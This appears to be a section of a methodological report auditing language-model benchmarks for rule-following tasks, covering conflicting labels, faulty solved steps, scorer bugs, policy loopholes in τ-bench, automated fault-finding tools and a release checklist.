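PolicyGuardBench tests whether models can tell if a web agent's recorded actions violate a policy. One policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent clicks a Products link when the risk is high. Two records contain this policy and the same 18 actions, but one is labeled "violation" and the other "no violation".

Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. A stricter version of the benchmark had already been released to keep the same action records from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it still contained all 279 conflicts. The strict test set has 60 conflicting groups, which contain 143 of its 11,545 records. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must get at least 61 of those 143 records wrong, so it can score at most 99.5%.

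That limit hardly matters until models come close to it. The conflicts are more worrying because they suggest that some labels are careless or depend on information the model isn't given. In ShARC, for example, two records contain the same question about a benefit, but the gold answer is "No" in one and a question about whether the applicant is Native American in the other. The fact that justifies the "No" appears only in an annotation that models never receive.

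Some of the solved steps that OpenExempt gives to models are wrong and conflict with its final answers. In one case, a solved step lists $4,450 as the most that a bankrupt couple can protect of the value of an $8,200 car, but the final answer protects the full value. The program for the solved step applied the exemption once, while the final calculation applied it twice, as the authors' notes on the law permit for a couple. The same kind of conflict occurs in 33 of the 100 cases in that part of the benchmark.

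To find out whether such steps mislead models, Xiao and Cai adapted 69 cases so that each had a single correct amount. They gave the models the original steps, corrected steps or no steps:

| Model | Original steps | Corrected steps | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 of 69 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 of 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 of 69 | 64 | 69 |

In one case, a couple had a car worth $54,990. They could protect $8,900 of its value with one exemption and $30,850 with another, leaving $15,240 unprotected. Haiku gave the correct answer without the solved steps. With the original solved steps, it used $4,450 instead of $8,900 for the first exemption and answered $19,690.

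The faulty steps clearly hurt Haiku, but the evidence for the other two models is weak, because each model's score differed by only a few cases between versions and each answered each version only once. All three models did best without any steps. A benchmark that supplies steps to make a task easier should therefore test whether the steps help.

### When old responses can be graded again

Rescoring is fair only if the model's input stays the same. If a repair changes the policy, the question or the case, the old responses answered a different prompt.

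| Repair | Does the model's input change? | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the zero rule to RuleArena's gold answers | No | Rescoring |
| Keep decimal points in LegalBench's scorer | No | Rescoring |
| Count missing ConditionalQA replies as zero | No | Rescoring |
| Remove PolicyGuardBench's conflicting records | No, but there are fewer cases | Rescoring the rest and reporting both totals |
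| Correct the solved steps in OpenExempt | Yes | New responses |
| Add missing tax rates to a LegalBench prompt | Yes | New responses |
| Tell models to minimise RuleArena's baggage fees | Yes | New responses to a changed task |

One LegalBench question asks whether someone with a taxable income of $97,407 owes $24,056 in tax. The prompt includes the start of the relevant law but stops before the tax rates. A model can answer correctly only by remembering the rates or guessing, so earlier responses to this question don't show whether a model can apply the rule.

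The baggage problem is about which bags get a passenger's free allowances. In one case, two ways of assigning the allowances give totals of $1,019 and $949, and the policy doesn't specify which to use. An instruction to choose the cheaper one leaves only one correct answer, but it also turns the task into an optimisation problem.

A similar distinction applies to the mortgage benchmark. If the homeowner's stored answer were mistakenly APPROVE, changing it to DENY would only require rescoring the existing responses. Changing F1 in the prompt from "above 680" to "at least 680" would require new responses from the models.

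Some repairs change the rule to fit the answers. In SOP-Bench's cases about abuse of a referral scheme, the written rule was to choose the category with the highest score, but nine stored answers conflicted with it. The maintainers kept the answers and changed the rule to give priority to categories that require closing the account. For one account, "No Violation" had four points and "Misleading Ad Copy" had three, so the old rule required no action and the new one closes the account. This changes the policy, and a response that correctly followed the old rule would fail under the new one. Xiao and Cai report that the maintainer called the change a clarification.

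### How far the audit can be trusted

Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose materials they could inspect, and they checked some more thoroughly than others. For example, they recalculated all 300 RuleArena tax answers but closely read only 41 ConditionalQA cases. Their results therefore can't establish an error rate for any whole benchmark, and a case they did not flag may still be wrong.

Language models helped with the review, and no legal or tax experts checked the findings. Anyone can confirm the problems with the decimal point, the missing replies and the conflicting labels by running the scorer or comparing the inputs. The lack of expert review matters more for questions of interpretation, such as whether a massage therapist's table counts as exempt property in a bankruptcy.

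The rescoring used three models and one response per case, so the size of the changes could differ for other models. The audit also did not recalculate earlier studies' rankings. It shows that the faults exist and can be large, but not how many published conclusions they have changed.

### Customer service tasks and their policies

τ-bench, which simulates customer service, has similar problems. Princeton's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version of the airline tasks that keeps only 26 of the original 50. The other 24 had faults such as wrong answers, ambiguous instructions, or answers that cancelled flights the airline's policy did not allow agents to cancel.

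Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, separates gold answers that no reading of the policy allows from those that follow from only one of several reasonable readings. Cases in the second group are underdetermined, and Cao calls the policy gaps that cause them loopholes. For example, τ²-bench's airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets any passenger pay for a better cabin. It does not specify whether a passenger who upgrades from basic economy can then change flights.

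Cao checked the policies clause by clause before looking at any agent's results, and found 15 loopholes in the airline's policy and two in the shop's. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks, where the software blocks the disputed actions. Excluding the seven tasks raises GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5%, while the other two models gain less than a point each. Cao takes this as a sign that the score penalises particular ways of resolving ambiguity. Seven tasks are too few to establish much about differences between models, but they show that some failures were defensible decisions.

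The next version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the airline tasks but not the policy's wording. Two tasks that depend on the upgrade rule now have opposite answers. The passenger may upgrade and then change flights in one task but not in the other. Adding one sentence to the policy would have settled both tasks and any later task that raises the same question.

Scorers can also miss real violations. *τ²-bench* requires shop agents to verify a customer's identity before looking up products. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents broke this rule in 17 of 1,368 runs and got full marks in 13 of those 17. Violations this rare barely affected the average score, but a company that cares about privacy would want to know about them.

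### Using models to find faults

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) uses language models to judge whether the expected behaviour in a task complies with the task's own policy. The judge receives the customer's request, the policy and the expected behaviour, and scores compliance from 1 to 10. It should lower the score for steps the policy doesn't allow and for missing required steps.

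The researchers tested this scoring method on 975 tasks written by five models of varying ability. Tasks from stronger models generally scored higher. Scores fell sharply when the researchers judged airline tasks by the shop's policy and shop tasks by the airline's. One person also rated 50 tasks, and these ratings had correlations of 0.32 to 0.67 with the judges' scores across three measures. Because this agreement is moderate, a low score doesn't justify deleting a task without reading it.

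Low-scoring airline tasks had five common faults:

- invented steps
- failure to collect required information
- no confirmation before an action
- wrong compensation
- forbidden actions

In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight, but the expected behaviour begins with helping them modify the booking.

The 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench averaged only 5.3 from one judge and 3.8 from another. The tasks' expected behaviour usually lists only the final outcome, and the judges deduct points for omitted steps even when the outcome is correct, so the low averages do not mean that half the tasks are wrong. The tasks tested only 31% to 46% of the policy's rules with requests that break them. This result may be more useful, because a benchmark can leave most of its policy untested even if all its gold answers are correct.

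*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which covers tasks with a definite output. A model receives the instructions, the reference program, the scorer and the software environment, looks for contradictions between them, and sorts what it finds into four categories and 14 subcategories. Comparing the parts catches faults that are invisible in any one of them. For example, one task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks, asked for drugs as SMILES strings, a notation for molecules, but the scorer searched for drug names.

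BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers confirmed, even though nine experts had reviewed the tasks before release. Because this count includes only faults BenchGuard found, it doesn't show how many it missed. A fairer test used 50 biology tasks from BIXBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20, for less than $15 in total.

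The five models also produced 272 findings that did not match the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues sorted through these in under an hour. Most were minor or debatable, but 24 pointed to five probable faults that the experts had missed, including a scorer that deletes minus signs. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve every repair, since a repair may change what the task measures.

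A loan benchmark with computed answers has the parts that BenchGuard compares, so BenchGuard could probably detect a mismatch between a prompt that requires "above 680" and a program that uses "at least 680". It would be less helpful if the prompt, the program and the scorer all had the same gap. BenchGuard is not designed for open-ended conversations.

### Whether a score measures the right thing

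A benchmark can pass all these checks and still measure the wrong ability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 conference papers, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers.

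Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Exact match was the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of benchmarks.

These figures are approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The papers also date from 2018 to 2024, before most of the rule-based benchmarks appeared.

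One of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations, to measure only the intended ability, is particularly relevant to the faults above. They advise authors to test how much a required format affects scores and to check any program that extracts answers. LegalBench's test of tax reasoning mostly measured whether models wrote amounts with cents.

### A release checklist

Each check below would probably have caught a fault described in this section. Several need only a short program. The first takes the most work but is also the most likely to reveal unwritten assumptions, such as the idea that a system log can excuse late coursework.

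| Check before release | Fault it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Two people work out the answers from exactly what the model sees, and note any gaps | LegalBench's missing tax rates, and the airline policy's silence on changing flights after an upgrade |
| A second programmer codes the rules from the prompt alone, and both programs run on every case | RuleArena's missing zero |
| Someone compares the programs' intermediate values as well as their final answers | The DeonticBench program that counts Bob twice |
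| The scorer grades the gold answers in several formats, including with cents and with an amount of zero | LegalBench's deleted decimal points and impossible zeros |
| The scorer grades deliberately wrong replies, such as a reversed verdict or a value just over the limit | The unchecked budgets in TheAgentCompany and the 24-hour limit in WorkArena++ |
| Someone deletes a correct reply and confirms that the score falls | ConditionalQA's missing replies |
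| A program searches for identical inputs with different gold answers | The conflicts in PolicyGuardBench and ShARC |
| A program compares every supplied step with the final answer | OpenExempt's $4,450 limit on an $8,200 car |
| After finding an unclear rule, the authors rewrite the policy and recheck every task that uses it | τ³-bench's opposite answers under one rule |
| The authors number each version of the policy, cases, answers and scorer, and save all responses with the version used | Old SOP-Bench responses graded under the amended rule |
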